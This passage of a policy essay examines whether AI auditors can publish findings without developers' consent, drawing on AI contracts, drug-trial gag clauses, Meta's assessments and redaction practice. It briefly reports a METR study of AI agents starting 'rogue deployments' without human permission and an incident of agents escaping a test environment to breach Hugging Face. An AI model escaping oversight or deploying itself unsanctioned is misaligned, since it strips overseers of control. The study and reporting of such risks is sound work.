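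A company can also improve its published result by holding a trial audit first. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a guide to the Act from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), suggests that developers consider one before the duty begins, to find and fix problems. This is sensible advice, and it may lead to real fixes. But the Act's audit section does not require the company to publish the trial or to mention an auditor it dismissed halfway through. It also does not require anyone to register an audit plan in advance.

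Two other provisions could help. The state must publish a list of the large developers that have filed the Act's yearly disclosure statement, so outsiders can check whether each has posted an audit. This avoids much of the uncertainty of Local Law 144, although a developer that wrongly failed to file would be missing from the list. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that published one favourable test and hid three unfavourable ones might be breaking this rule, but the Act allows the defence that it acted reasonably and in good faith.

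### New York's bill for licensed examiners

New York may go further than Illinois. In late October 2026, state legislators Andrew Gounardes and Jordan Wright introduced the RAISE Act 2.0. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), the bill would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion over three years on developing frontier models, including those yet to release a product. State-licensed independent examiners would evaluate the companies' safety practices and risk assessments.

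Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for such laws, told StateScoop that the public now depends largely on what companies volunteer and what employees reveal at some risk to their careers. Snyder cited a July 2026 incident in which AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The outside researchers who investigated had only a few days and limited access to company information.

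Licensing could discourage auditors from passing everyone, because the state could withdraw their licences. It would do less about selective disclosure unless auditors' findings also had to be published. To prevent that too, legislators could require auditors to notify the state when each audit begins, and have the state publish the notice.

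## Can an auditor publish without the auditee's consent?

An auditor usually can't publish without the auditee's consent. Where no law requires publication, the contract determines what an auditor can publish, and AI developers have often kept the right to approve what outside evaluators write about unreleased models. Some of these terms loosened in 2026. By November, METR could publish its findings about Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, without the company's approval, but Anthropic could still remove the evidence behind them.

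### Gag clauses in drug trials

Medical researchers learned from two disputes in the 1990s how much power such clauses give a sponsor. In 1987 the company that made Synthroid, a thyroid drug, hired Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with three competing products. Synthroid cost more than the others, so the company, later known as Boots Pharmaceuticals, had good reason to hope it would prove superior. By 1990 Dong had found that the four products were equivalent, but her contract barred her from publishing without the company's written consent.

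Boots spent years attacking the study, although the university's own inquiries found only minor, easily corrected problems. The medical journal *JAMA* accepted Dong's article, but she withdrew it in January 1995, shortly before it was due to appear, because Boots had threatened to sue and the university would not defend her. Meanwhile, Boots employees published a critical reanalysis of her data. *JAMA* printed the article in April 1997, about seven years after the study produced its results. By then the *Wall Street Journal* had exposed the dispute and Synthroid's new owner had dropped its objection.

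The second dispute concerned patients' safety. Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, was testing deferiprone, a drug that removes excess iron from the body. In 1996 she concluded that it was losing its effect in some patients and decided to tell them. The manufacturer, Apotex, disagreed with her reading of the data, stopped the trials, and warned her of legal action if she disclosed the risk. She told her patients anyway, and *The New England Journal of Medicine* published her findings in 1998. Other researchers disputed her conclusions, and regulators later approved the drug. But a right to publish would have mattered whether or not she was correct, because other doctors needed to see the data to judge the dispute.

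In September 2001, the committee of journal editors that later required trial registration said in a joint statement that its members would not review or publish articles based on studies whose terms gave the sponsor sole control of the data or let the sponsor withhold publication. Like the registration rule, this policy bound companies before they knew the results.

In a 2006 article in *JAMA*, Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues examined the protocols of 44 industry-initiated trials that ethics committees in Copenhagen had approved in 1994 and 1995. Forty of the protocols (91%) restricted the researchers' right to publish. In half of the 44, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the articles that came out of these trials mentioned the restrictions. All the protocols predate the editors' statement, so they can't show whether it worked.

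### What OpenAI's contracts allow

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces excerpts from the company's normally confidential agreements with outside testers. One excerpt lets the auditor use its work for non-commercial research and academic publication, provided that it does not disclose confidential information without written permission and that OpenAI approves the text in writing before publication.

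The definition of confidential information covers OpenAI's unreleased models, everything those models produce, and anything the auditor creates or discovers by using them. A model counts as unreleased if it is not public when the auditor proposes to publish. An auditor therefore has a better chance of publishing its results once the model is released, but results about a model that OpenAI never releases stay confidential. If an outside auditor had tested GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September 2026, these terms would have barred it from publishing its findings without the company's consent.

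The definition also covers "versions and snapshots" of a model. Auditors often test an early version, which the developer may change before launch. Their results might remain confidential even after the finished model is released publicly.

A second, stricter excerpt treats all the auditor's work product as confidential, along with the terms of the contract. An auditor whose report OpenAI refused to approve might therefore be unable to tell anyone which clause prevented publication. A third excerpt, apparently from a different kind of agreement, is less restrictive. It lets researchers publish non-commercial results from publicly available versions without approval, and it lifts confidentiality from most other information, but not trade secrets, after two years. Two years is a long time in this industry, since OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6.1 Astra in about 13 months. The same excerpt permits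 disclosures required by law or court order, so a legal duty to publish could override the contract.

OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and to check facts. Both reasons are legitimate, but neither requires a veto. If an auditor gets a fact wrong, OpenAI can point out the error, and if the two still disagree, the auditor can print the company's objection beside the finding. The excerpts don't limit OpenAI to these two reasons for refusing approval. They also set no deadline for its answer and give the auditor no appeal.

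As evidence that the system works, OpenAI lists three reports that evaluators published after its review. METR and the security firm Irregular wrote about GPT-5, and Apollo Research about the earlier model o1. These reports show that OpenAI approves some publications. To learn whether it approves unfavourable ones as readily, outsiders would need to know how many reports it refused or cut, and how many evaluators never submitted one because they expected a refusal.

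OpenAI's payment terms are better. It offers all its outside assessors payment in money or free use of its models, though some decline. The payment never depends on the results.

### METR's pilot with four developers

METR did its early work with developers under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to disclose what it found. It responded by saying, in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that it had not meant to claim to have audited anyone. It added that any expansion of its work would depend partly on whether companies wanted to cooperate and gave it enough access.

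METR obtained much better terms for a pilot in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and to non-public information. METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start small ones but could not make them highly robust.

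METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a joint public report that did not need any company's approval. METR sent them a draft one week before publication as a courtesy, then made minor corrections and added some information in response to their comments.

A company could also leave the pilot without the public learning that it had taken part, as long as it had not yet approved the release of any non-public information. If six companies had joined and two had left after METR privately judged them careless, the public report would have covered only the other four, and readers would not have known that METR had judged a third of the original group careless. There is no sign that this happened, but the terms were designed so that outsiders would not know if it had.

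Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. In its redaction statement, METR said that, apart from cases noted in the report, nothing removed was important to its conclusions. METR judged importance itself, and it acknowledges that companies removed some interesting details that supported its key claims and that it did not flag each of these removals.

METR openly says it accepted these terms because it depends on good working relationships with the companies. This influenced the pilot's design and smaller decisions along the way. METR offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a fairly high bar for challenging a redaction. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

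METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful auditor might reasonably drop a weak, marginal claim about anyone. The missing comparisons between developers are a greater loss. A government choosing between two developers would want to know which one monitors its agents better. METR had seen private information from both, and no contract stopped it from comparing them.

A lack of money probably doesn't explain this restraint, since METR's *Updates* of August 2026 list about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. METR needed the companies to keep giving it access more than it needed their fees.

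### How Anthropic's terms changed in the autumn of 2026

METR has repeatedly examined Anthropic's models and risk reports, under terms that changed considerably within about two months. On September 1, 2026, it published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had done without pay (METR, 2026). METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text, which also appeared in Anthropic's system card. Readers can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed.

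On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would receive access similar to an employee's and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it could not publish all its safety information because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so it would show this information to evaluators, who would share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic could not veto the team's findings. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company could still require the team to redact certain sensitive findings.

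The next METR review to appear still followed older terms, because the reviewers had started before the announcement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the text. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. This is reassuring about that review, but an unused veto can still influence a text, because the reviewers know about it as they write.

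METR published two further documents on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company with a veto over publication might well have objected to the statement about the threshold.

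The other document was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from both documents. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

In the assessment, METR used that right to report that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

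| Arrangement | Could the company block publication? | Could it remove passages? | Could the auditor disclose removals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published excerpts, November 2025 | Yes, for work on unreleased models | Yes, by withholding approval | The excerpts give no such right |
| METR's pilot, February to March 2026 | No, but a company could leave silently | Yes, non-public information | Yes, if METR judged them important |
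| METR's summary on Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Not disclosed | Yes, subject to METR's sign-off | Not disclosed |
| Jurkovic and colleagues' review, October 2026 | Yes | Yes, any part | They reported that there were none |
| METR's two documents, November 2026 | No | Yes, any non-public information | Yes |

The November terms are a real improvement, but a power to remove "any non-public information" is very broad, because most of what an auditor with employee-like access learns is non-public. METR could still publish its conclusions and tell readers that evidence was missing, so this power falls short of a veto. Readers then have to trust METR's judgement, since they cannot check its reasoning.

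Liam Byrne, the chair of a British House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic on November 27 for the unredacted assessment. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on December 4. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. White also said that Anthropic broadly agreed with the report, and cited METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

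Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne argued that commercial sensitivity may justify keeping material from the public but doesn't prevent a company from showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. This is a good answer to Anthropic's stated reason, provided the committee can keep the material secret.

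A right to publish is also useless to an auditor that is never given access. In September 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. A developer that dislikes an auditor's terms can usually decline the audit or choose another auditor.

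### What industry and evaluators ask for

Guidance from AI developers does little to help auditors publish without consent. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, published a report on outside assessments in August 2025. It recommends that assessors be independent in their judgement, document their methods clearly, report their results comprehensively, receive only the minimum information they need and keep to confidentiality agreements. It does not list a right to publish among the elements of an effective assessment. An assessor could therefore meet its standard for comprehensive reporting by sending a full report to the developer alone.

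Evaluators have started to set their own conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations that includes METR, has issued a standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations.

A shared standard such as AEF-1 could ease Cathy O'Neil's worry that insisting on disclosure would drive clients away. If all the evaluators with the necessary skill insist on the right to publish, a developer must accept this or go without a credible audit. Few such organisations exist at present, so it is easier for them to act together. But AEF-1 binds only the organisations that adopt it, and a large consulting firm with no interest in publishing could still take the work.

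### Final say over the papers on Meta's platforms

In 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, gave outside academics stronger publication rights than any of the AI contracts described here. It worked with them to study how Facebook and Instagram affected Americans during that year's presidential election. Meta covered the research costs but did not pay the academics. They registered their plans in advance, and the lead academics had the final say over the papers' content. Meta could object on grounds such as users' privacy or its legal obligations, but it could not suppress a result for being embarrassing. The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023.

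Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as an independent rapporteur. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but described the academics' position as "independence by permission" and did not recommend the arrangement as a model for future work. The academics could publish whatever they found, but they depended on Meta to know what they could look for, because its staff handled the raw data and knew far more about what data existed and how the platforms worked.

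A later dispute illustrates the danger. In one experiment, the researchers replaced some users' algorithmically ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. These users' political attitudes did not noticeably change, but they saw more content from untrustworthy sources. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its ordinary algorithm during the experiment, around the election, which temporarily reduced the spread of untrustworthy news. The comparison may therefore have made the algorithm look better than it normally was.

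A registered plan and a right to publish could not prevent this, because the problem lay in the system under study. An auditor's contract should therefore require the company to report any change it makes to the system during the audit, and let the auditor publish those changes too. Unlike a commercial auditor, Meta's outside academics had university jobs and did not need Meta to hire them again.

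### When the company threatens to sue

An auditor who publishes without permission may face a claim for breach of contract, which is hard to defend against. An auditor sued for libel can usually win by showing that the report is true, but truth is generally no defence to a claim for breach of confidentiality, because the complaint is that the auditor revealed something it had promised to keep secret. The legal costs alone may deter a small nonprofit, even if it expects to win. Dong worked at a large university and her article had been accepted, but she withdrew it when the university would not defend her.

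Existing law offers some protection for reporting to the authorities. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields individuals, including contractors and consultants, from trade secret liability if they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. This would help an auditor who discovered a crime, but not one who wanted to publish a poor test result, because selling a chatbot that performs poorly is usually legal.

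Brundage and colleagues recommend that policymakers and developers create targeted safe harbours for researchers and auditors who act in good faith. The protection would depend on the auditor following established best practices, and it should not leave a gap in liability. An auditor who carelessly leaked working attack code, for instance, should still be liable for the damage. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a similar protection, in which AI companies would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety testing. That proposal mainly helps people who test public products without a contract. A commissioned auditor has signed a confidentiality agreement, so its protection has to be written into that agreement.

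### A workable clause

The following terms would let an auditor publish while protecting the information that a company has good reason to keep secret.

| Subject | Proposed term |
|---|---|
| Publication | The auditor may publish its findings, and the terms of this clause, without the company's approval |
| Review period | The company has 21 days to comment on a draft; if it does not reply, the auditor may publish |
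| Grounds for removal | The company may ask the auditor to remove only personal data, trade secrets and details that would help someone cause serious harm, with a reason for each passage |
| Disputes | An arbitrator whom both sides chose before testing decides within 14 days; the auditor may publish the undisputed parts in the meantime |
| Withdrawal | If the audit stops after the auditor gains access, the auditor may publish the date, the stage it had reached and who ended it |
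| Payment | The company pays the full fee to a third party before testing; the auditor receives it for the work done, whatever the result |
| Legal claims | The company will not sue over a publication that followed these steps, and will pay the auditor's costs if it sues and loses |

Twenty-one days is three times as long as METR gave the companies in its pilot, and should be enough for engineers to check the facts and lawyers to look for secrets. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without gaining undue influence over the conclusions. The auditor should therefore consider every comment but have the final say on wording. If the auditor has found a security flaw, the company may need longer to fix it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally allows 90 days. An AI auditor could withhold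 the details of an attack for the same period and still report on time that it had found a serious flaw.

Trade secrets are likely to cause the most arguments, because a company can claim that almost anything it hasn't published would help a competitor. The arbitrator could ask whether a passage reveals a specific method or figure that a competitor could use. Under this test, Anthropic could probably have defended some of its redactions in November, because information about how a company speeds up its research is valuable to rivals. But it could not have removed a passage merely because the information was non-public. The company should never be able to remove the auditor's overall conclusion or the auditor's statement about what is missing. If the conclusion would reveal a secret, the arbitrator can approve more general wording.

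Both sides should choose the arbitrator at the start, since they are unlikely to agree on anyone once they have seen a bad result. The arbitrator needs enough technical knowledge to judge the claims and permission to read the disputed passages. The company should pay, because otherwise it could run up a small auditor's costs by disputing every page. The final report should state how many passages the company challenged and how many the arbitrator removed, so that the public could see if the company had made frivolous objections.

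The withdrawal term may make some companies less willing to cooperate with an auditor. A nervous company can join a voluntary exercise more easily if it can leave silently, and METR offered that option with its relationship with companies in mind. The proposed term still lets a company withdraw quietly before the auditor gains access, when there are no results to hide. After that, readers can learn something from a withdrawal even if the reason is innocent, and the company can publish its own explanation.

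If an auditor is paid whatever the result, the company can't withhold the fee for an unfavourable report, but it can still hire someone else next time. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier AI companies pool their money in a common assessment fund, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the founding members. An auditor's income would then depend less on pleasing any one company, provided the companies didn't also control whom the fund hired. Auditors need a similar guarantee of access. A developer could commit to giving the same auditor access to its next three major models, so that the auditor wouldn't lose access after one unfavourable report.

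If the company quotes or criticises an audit in public before the review period ends, the contract should also let the auditor reply immediately, leaving out only the kinds of information that the clause protects. Boots employees could publish their criticism of Dong's study while she could not publish the study itself.

An auditor with all these rights might still withhold results to please a client. The clause can prevent much of this by requiring the auditor to publish, by a fixed date, the result of every measure in the registered audit plan. The company would then have less reason to blame the auditor for including an unflattering result.

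## How much of an audit report should be public?

An auditor with the right to publish still has to decide how much of the report to release. At a minimum, the public should get the result of every planned test with its pass mark, a description of the conditions the auditor worked under, and a reason for each removed passage. A company that releases much less than this can badly mislead readers even if every sentence it publishes is true.

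Suppose an auditor puts 1,000 health questions to a chatbot. It answers all 950 routine questions safely but gives harmful advice on 20 of the 50 that describe emergencies. The company can truthfully write that 98% of the answers were safe, even though only 60% of the answers about emergencies were.

Leaving out the uncertainty can also mislead. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's AI safety institute, gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 right may be no better. A summary that ranked the rival first would reflect the scores accurately but could be wrong about which model is better.

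### Tamiflu and the missing study reports

Before the 2009 influenza pandemic, the United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of Tamiflu, Roche's brand of oseltamivir. Health agencies in several countries said the drug reduced complications. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) traced most, and perhaps all, of these claims to one 2003 article that combined ten of Roche's trials. Journals had published only two of the ten, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*.

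Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, used the article in its 2006 review and reported that Tamiflu helped prevent complications such as pneumonia. The FDA knew of the same trials and disagreed. It made Roche state on the label that the drug had no proven effect on complications, and cited the company for claiming otherwise.

In 2009 the Cochrane reviewers asked Roche for the underlying data. They later concluded that they needed the clinical study reports, the fullest accounts of trials. Each can run to thousands of pages and includes the protocol and analysis plan. Roche offered a contract that would have made the reviewers keep both the data and the contract secret, and they refused to sign. In December Roche publicly promised "full study reports" on the ten trials within days, but it sent only about 3,200 pages, without the protocols. Over the next year and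 a half it questioned the reviewers' independence and told them they already had "all the detail you need".

The EMA, the EU's drug regulator, released tens of thousands more pages in 2011 in response to a freedom-of-information request. But the agency lacked full reports on at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never asked for them. Roche finally supplied the complete data in 2013.

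*Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) is based on 107 study reports covering Tamiflu and a similar drug. Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It had no significant effect on hospital admissions and caused vomiting in about one adult in 22. The reviewers had also found serious adverse events in trials whose published articles reported none.

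A summary could truthfully report that adults who took Tamiflu had significantly fewer cases of pneumonia, by one percentage point, and leave out that patients had reported these cases themselves and nobody had verified them. In the five trials with a more detailed diagnostic form, the effect was not significant. The reviewers concluded that the trials could not show whether the drug reduced complications, because none of them included a definition of pneumonia.

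Roche called the review's methods "often unclear and inappropriate", according to Pulse's *Gold standard review casts further doubt on benefit of antivirals for flu*. A later analysis with about 3,400 more patients, *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*, also found little or no effect on hospital admissions, although the industry-sponsored trials alone did suggest one. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* cites observational studies in which the drug appeared to prevent deaths among severely ill patients. Full reports didn't end the argument, but they let outsiders check claims they previously had to take on trust.

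Study reports for other drugs are also much more complete than the published articles. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* describes a check of documents from 16 drug assessments for 12 basic items, such as the main outcome and the harms. The study reports gave complete information on 90% of the items, compared with 46% for the journal articles.

The missing details would sometimes reflect well on the company. *Diclofenac Potassium in Acute Postoperative Pain and Dysmenorrhoea* compared study reports averaging 181 pages with articles averaging 13. The articles omitted so much about the methods that the trials looked less reliable than they were.

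The European Medicines Agency (EMA) was already changing its policy when the Tamiflu reviewers approached it. In 2010 the European Ombudsman had criticised it for refusing to give two researchers the reports on two anti-obesity drugs. That November, the EMA announced plans to publish study reports routinely after deciding on a drug. It adopted a formal policy in 2014 and published the first reports in October 2016. According to the EMA's *Clinical data publication*, it later suspended publication for all but COVID-19 medicines, then resumed it for new active substances that its experts had assessed from September 2023 onwards.

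### Meta's four pages on India

In late 2019 Meta hired the law firm Foley Hoag to assess the company's effect on human rights in India. Civil society groups had accused Meta of letting hate speech and incitement spread on its platforms, where algorithms help determine what people see. The firm interviewed 40 activists, academics and journalists and surveyed more than 2,000 other people.

Research for the human rights impact assessment of Facebook in India ended in June 2021. In January 2022, campaigners asked for the report in an open letter, APC's *Release of the Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in India* (2022). They cited a newspaper report that Meta's human rights team had taken steps that could look like an attempt to narrow the assessment. In July 2022, Meta released a four-page summary it had written itself. It had no plans to publish anything more, according to Human Rights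 Watch's *Meta and Hate Speech in India* (2022).

In the summary, Meta reported the firm's praise in some detail, including a finding that its platforms gave civil society "an invaluable space" to organise. It named the recommendations only by broad area, such as content moderation, and then described its own measures. On the most contentious accusation, that Facebook's moderation favoured India's ruling party, Meta wrote that the assessors "did not assess or reach conclusions about whether such bias existed".

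That sentence may well be true, and Meta deserves some credit for including it. But readers can't tell whether Foley Hoag chose to leave the question out, lacked the necessary access, or was following instructions. One of the people interviewed, the legal scholar Ritumbra Manuvie, told TIME that she and others had warned the firm about groups using Facebook to hunt down interfaith couples. The summary doesn't mention this, and outsiders don't know whether the full report does.

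Meta (2022) defended the short version on safety grounds. The United Nations' principles on business and human rights advise companies against disclosures that endanger affected people or staff. Meta added that no other technology company had published findings from an assessment of this kind. Human Rights Watch had already argued in July that the same principles require companies to disclose enough for the public to judge how they are dealing with harm. The free-speech group ARTICLE 19 did not accept, in *Meta*, that the four pages were even a summary of the assessment.

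The safety argument is serious, but it doesn't justify everything Meta withheld. Foley Hoag never told Meta who the interviewees were, so removing their names should not have been hard, although the details of an incident can still identify a witness. Recommendations to the company are much less likely to put anyone in danger. Meta had already published the recommendations from its Cambodia assessment, even though the security situation and COVID-19 had stopped it from briefing the people affected there. It had also released its Myanmar assessment in full.

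### From a verdict to the full report

| Option | What the public gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail only | The verdict | Readers can't tell how hard the tests were or how close the result was |
| Standard summary | Scope, conclusions and how certain they are | One bad result can disappear into an average |
| Redacted report | Tests, results and reasoning, with visible gaps | Heavy removals can leave little to check |
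| Full report to a regulator, with a public summary | The summary, and possibly the regulator's view of it | The regulator may not read the report or speak up |
| Full public report | Everything | It can expose secrets and help attackers |

Brundage and colleagues propose something closest to the fourth option. They would give the full report to the company's board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The public would get a standard summary of the scope, the level of assurance and the conclusions, and the auditor would attest that the company's summary was fair. An arbitrator or a standard-setting body would settle disputes over redactions.

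They also want the report to list anything the auditor did not examine and say why. In the India case, this rule would have made Foley Hoag explain why it had not assessed bias. The attestation would also have required the firm to judge whether Meta's four-page summary was fair. But an auditor can honestly approve a summary that omits a failed test if the overall conclusion is favourable, so the attestation should also confirm that the summary lists every failure.

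The Tamiflu case shows the risk of relying on a regulator alone. The US government was buying the drug to reduce complications from influenza, a benefit that the FDA considered unproven. Doshi and colleagues note that the FDA never challenged the US health department for claiming this benefit.

In a post, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada favours something between a redacted report and a full one. It wants evaluators to maximise transparency by default and always disclose the purpose, method, system settings, limitations and conflicts of interest. Evaluators would withhold hazardous material and test questions that publication would spoil. The post uses "selective disclosure" to mean withholding these dangerous details, not unfavourable results. Its examples of what to withhold do not include trade secrets. Britain's AISI describes the post as "a case for maximum transparency"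 in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The best arrangement gives the public a redacted report with a one-page summary by the auditor, and gives a regulator the full text with a reason for each redaction, as under Europe's Digital Services Act. The summary is necessary because few people will read a long technical document. Experts told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers have little time for evaluation reports and tend to read them only at a high level.

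### What readers need besides the results

Staufer and colleagues propose that every report include an "audit card" with the context that readers need to interpret it. The card covers six matters:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and when the findings will be out of date
- how they did it
- what access, time, money and computing power they had
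- how the company chose and paid them
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can report errors

Throughout, the auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

Much of this was missing from the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues scored. Only seven specified the auditors' access or resources, so readers of the other 13 couldn't tell whether a clean result came from a month of testing or an afternoon. Twelve described the auditors' expertise, but only three described their background. Four disclosed whether anyone had reviewed the report before publication, and none stated what would make its findings obsolete. Only three gave any information on selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and it tended to cover people hired as a human comparison group, not the main auditors.

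The scores measure only what the reports disclosed, and a careful evaluator may have left out the details. The newest reports date from early 2025, so practice may have improved since. But the rules gave evaluators little reason to include this context. Of the 21 laws, company policies and other frameworks the researchers examined, only two called for disclosure of auditors' access and resources.

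Little information about an auditor's time and access is sensitive. A company would rarely lose a trade secret by disclosing that an auditor had ten days and could not see the model's training data. A company that wants to remove such facts from the public report is more likely worried that they make the audit look weak.

### Which reasons justify a removal?

The European Medicines Agency has tested companies' claims about trade secrets on a large scale. In the agency's first year of publishing clinical data, drug companies made 454 requests to remove commercially confidential information, according to its *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018). The agency accepted 24%. It most often rejected requests because the justification was weak, and next most often because the information was already public. Only 134 of about 1.3 million pages had anything removed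 as commercially confidential.

AI companies would probably win confidentiality claims more often than drug companies, because a patent can protect a drug after everyone knows its formula, while a training method may be valuable only while it is secret. The EMA's figure also excludes information that companies left out of their reports. Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA’s Clinical Data Publication Policy* relays a drug company official's advice that the safest course is to keep confidential information out of study reports. An AI audit plan should therefore specify what the report must contain.

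An auditor can leave a training method, a supplier's terms or an unreleased product's name out of the public report and still publish the score. If the score would help competitors, the auditor can instead state whether it met the pass mark.

Personal data is a good reason to remove details about people, but almost never to hide a finding. The auditor can replace names with roles, paraphrase users' conversations and combine any groups small enough for a reader to identify someone. The European Medicines Agency makes drug companies publish an account of how they anonymised each report and how much useful information was lost. An AI auditor could publish a similar account in one paragraph.

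Auditors need to keep test questions private because developers may train later models on anything public, deliberately or not. The next audit would then measure whether the model had seen the answers. The Canadian institute warns that publishing even part of a test set lets developers generate similar questions for training, so auditors may have to withhold most of it. They can still publish the number and type of questions, how they wrote and checked them, a few invented examples, and the scores. Once auditors retire a test, they can publish its questions if they are harmless.

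The strongest reason to keep parts of an audit report secret is that publishing them could help attackers. A detailed account of how testers broke a chatbot's safeguards, for example, would show others how to do the same. The Canadian institute would send that account securely to the developer and trusted government bodies, and give the public only a general description. After a short delay for repairs, the auditor should publish the failure in broad terms even if the developer can't fix the flaw, because customers need to know that the safeguards failed.

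Redactions should be visible, whatever the reason for them. The EMA covers each one with a labelled box, in one colour for personal data and another for commercial secrets, so readers can see how much is missing and why. An auditor can also explain in a redaction statement, as METR has, whether the missing material mattered.

### A redacted report that still discloses a failure

Suppose an auditor registers four tests of a coding assistant and publishes this table.

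| Planned test | Pass mark | Result | Removed, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses requests for malicious code | At least 490 of 500 | 496: pass | The requests, which the auditor will reuse |
| Withstands expert attackers | No full bypass of its safeguards in 80 hours | Two bypasses: **fail** | Both methods, which would help attackers |
| Keeps one customer's code out of another's answers | No leaks in 1,000 attempts | None: pass | The filter's design, a trade secret |
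| Staff respond correctly to a simulated incident | At least 9 of 10 | 9: pass | Names and job titles |

If the company wrote its own summary, it could truthfully report that the assistant refused 99.2% of malicious requests and leaked no customer's code. The table includes those results but also shows that experts broke the safeguards twice, without giving an attacker either method.

If the company persuaded the auditor to delete the second row, readers could see from the registered plan that one of the four tests was missing. For a sealed plan, the registry should publish the number of tests at the start so that readers can make the same check. If even the subject of a test is too dangerous to name, its row can read "Misuse, details withheld: fail".

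## Would compulsory disclosure discourage testing, and who could enforce it?

A duty to publish every audit could lead some companies to stop testing, because a company that doesn't test has no bad results to publish. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly in models of sellers who can learn more about a product than their buyers can. In these models, mandatory disclosure can discourage testing, but the effect is smaller if the company also has a duty to test or would lose customers by not testing.

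### Why a rule might be unnecessary

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) argues that sellers with rational buyers will reveal the truth voluntarily. Suppose a closed box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. Without a label, they conclude that the box is empty. A seller with any apples therefore does best by stating the exact number. This holds even for a monopolist who will never deal with the same buyers again and so has the most to gain from misleading them. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) similarly found that buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

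If what economists call unravelling happened with audits, a company whose chatbot scored 97% would publish the score to distinguish itself from companies that scored 96%. Those companies would then publish to distinguish themselves from companies that scored 95%, and so on, until only the lowest-scoring companies remained silent.

Unravelling happens only if disclosure is cheap and easy to verify, and buyers assume the worst when a seller stays silent. Buyers must also know that the seller has the information. In Grossman's example, they know that the seller has counted the apples. Buyers of AI systems usually don't know whether an audit took place.

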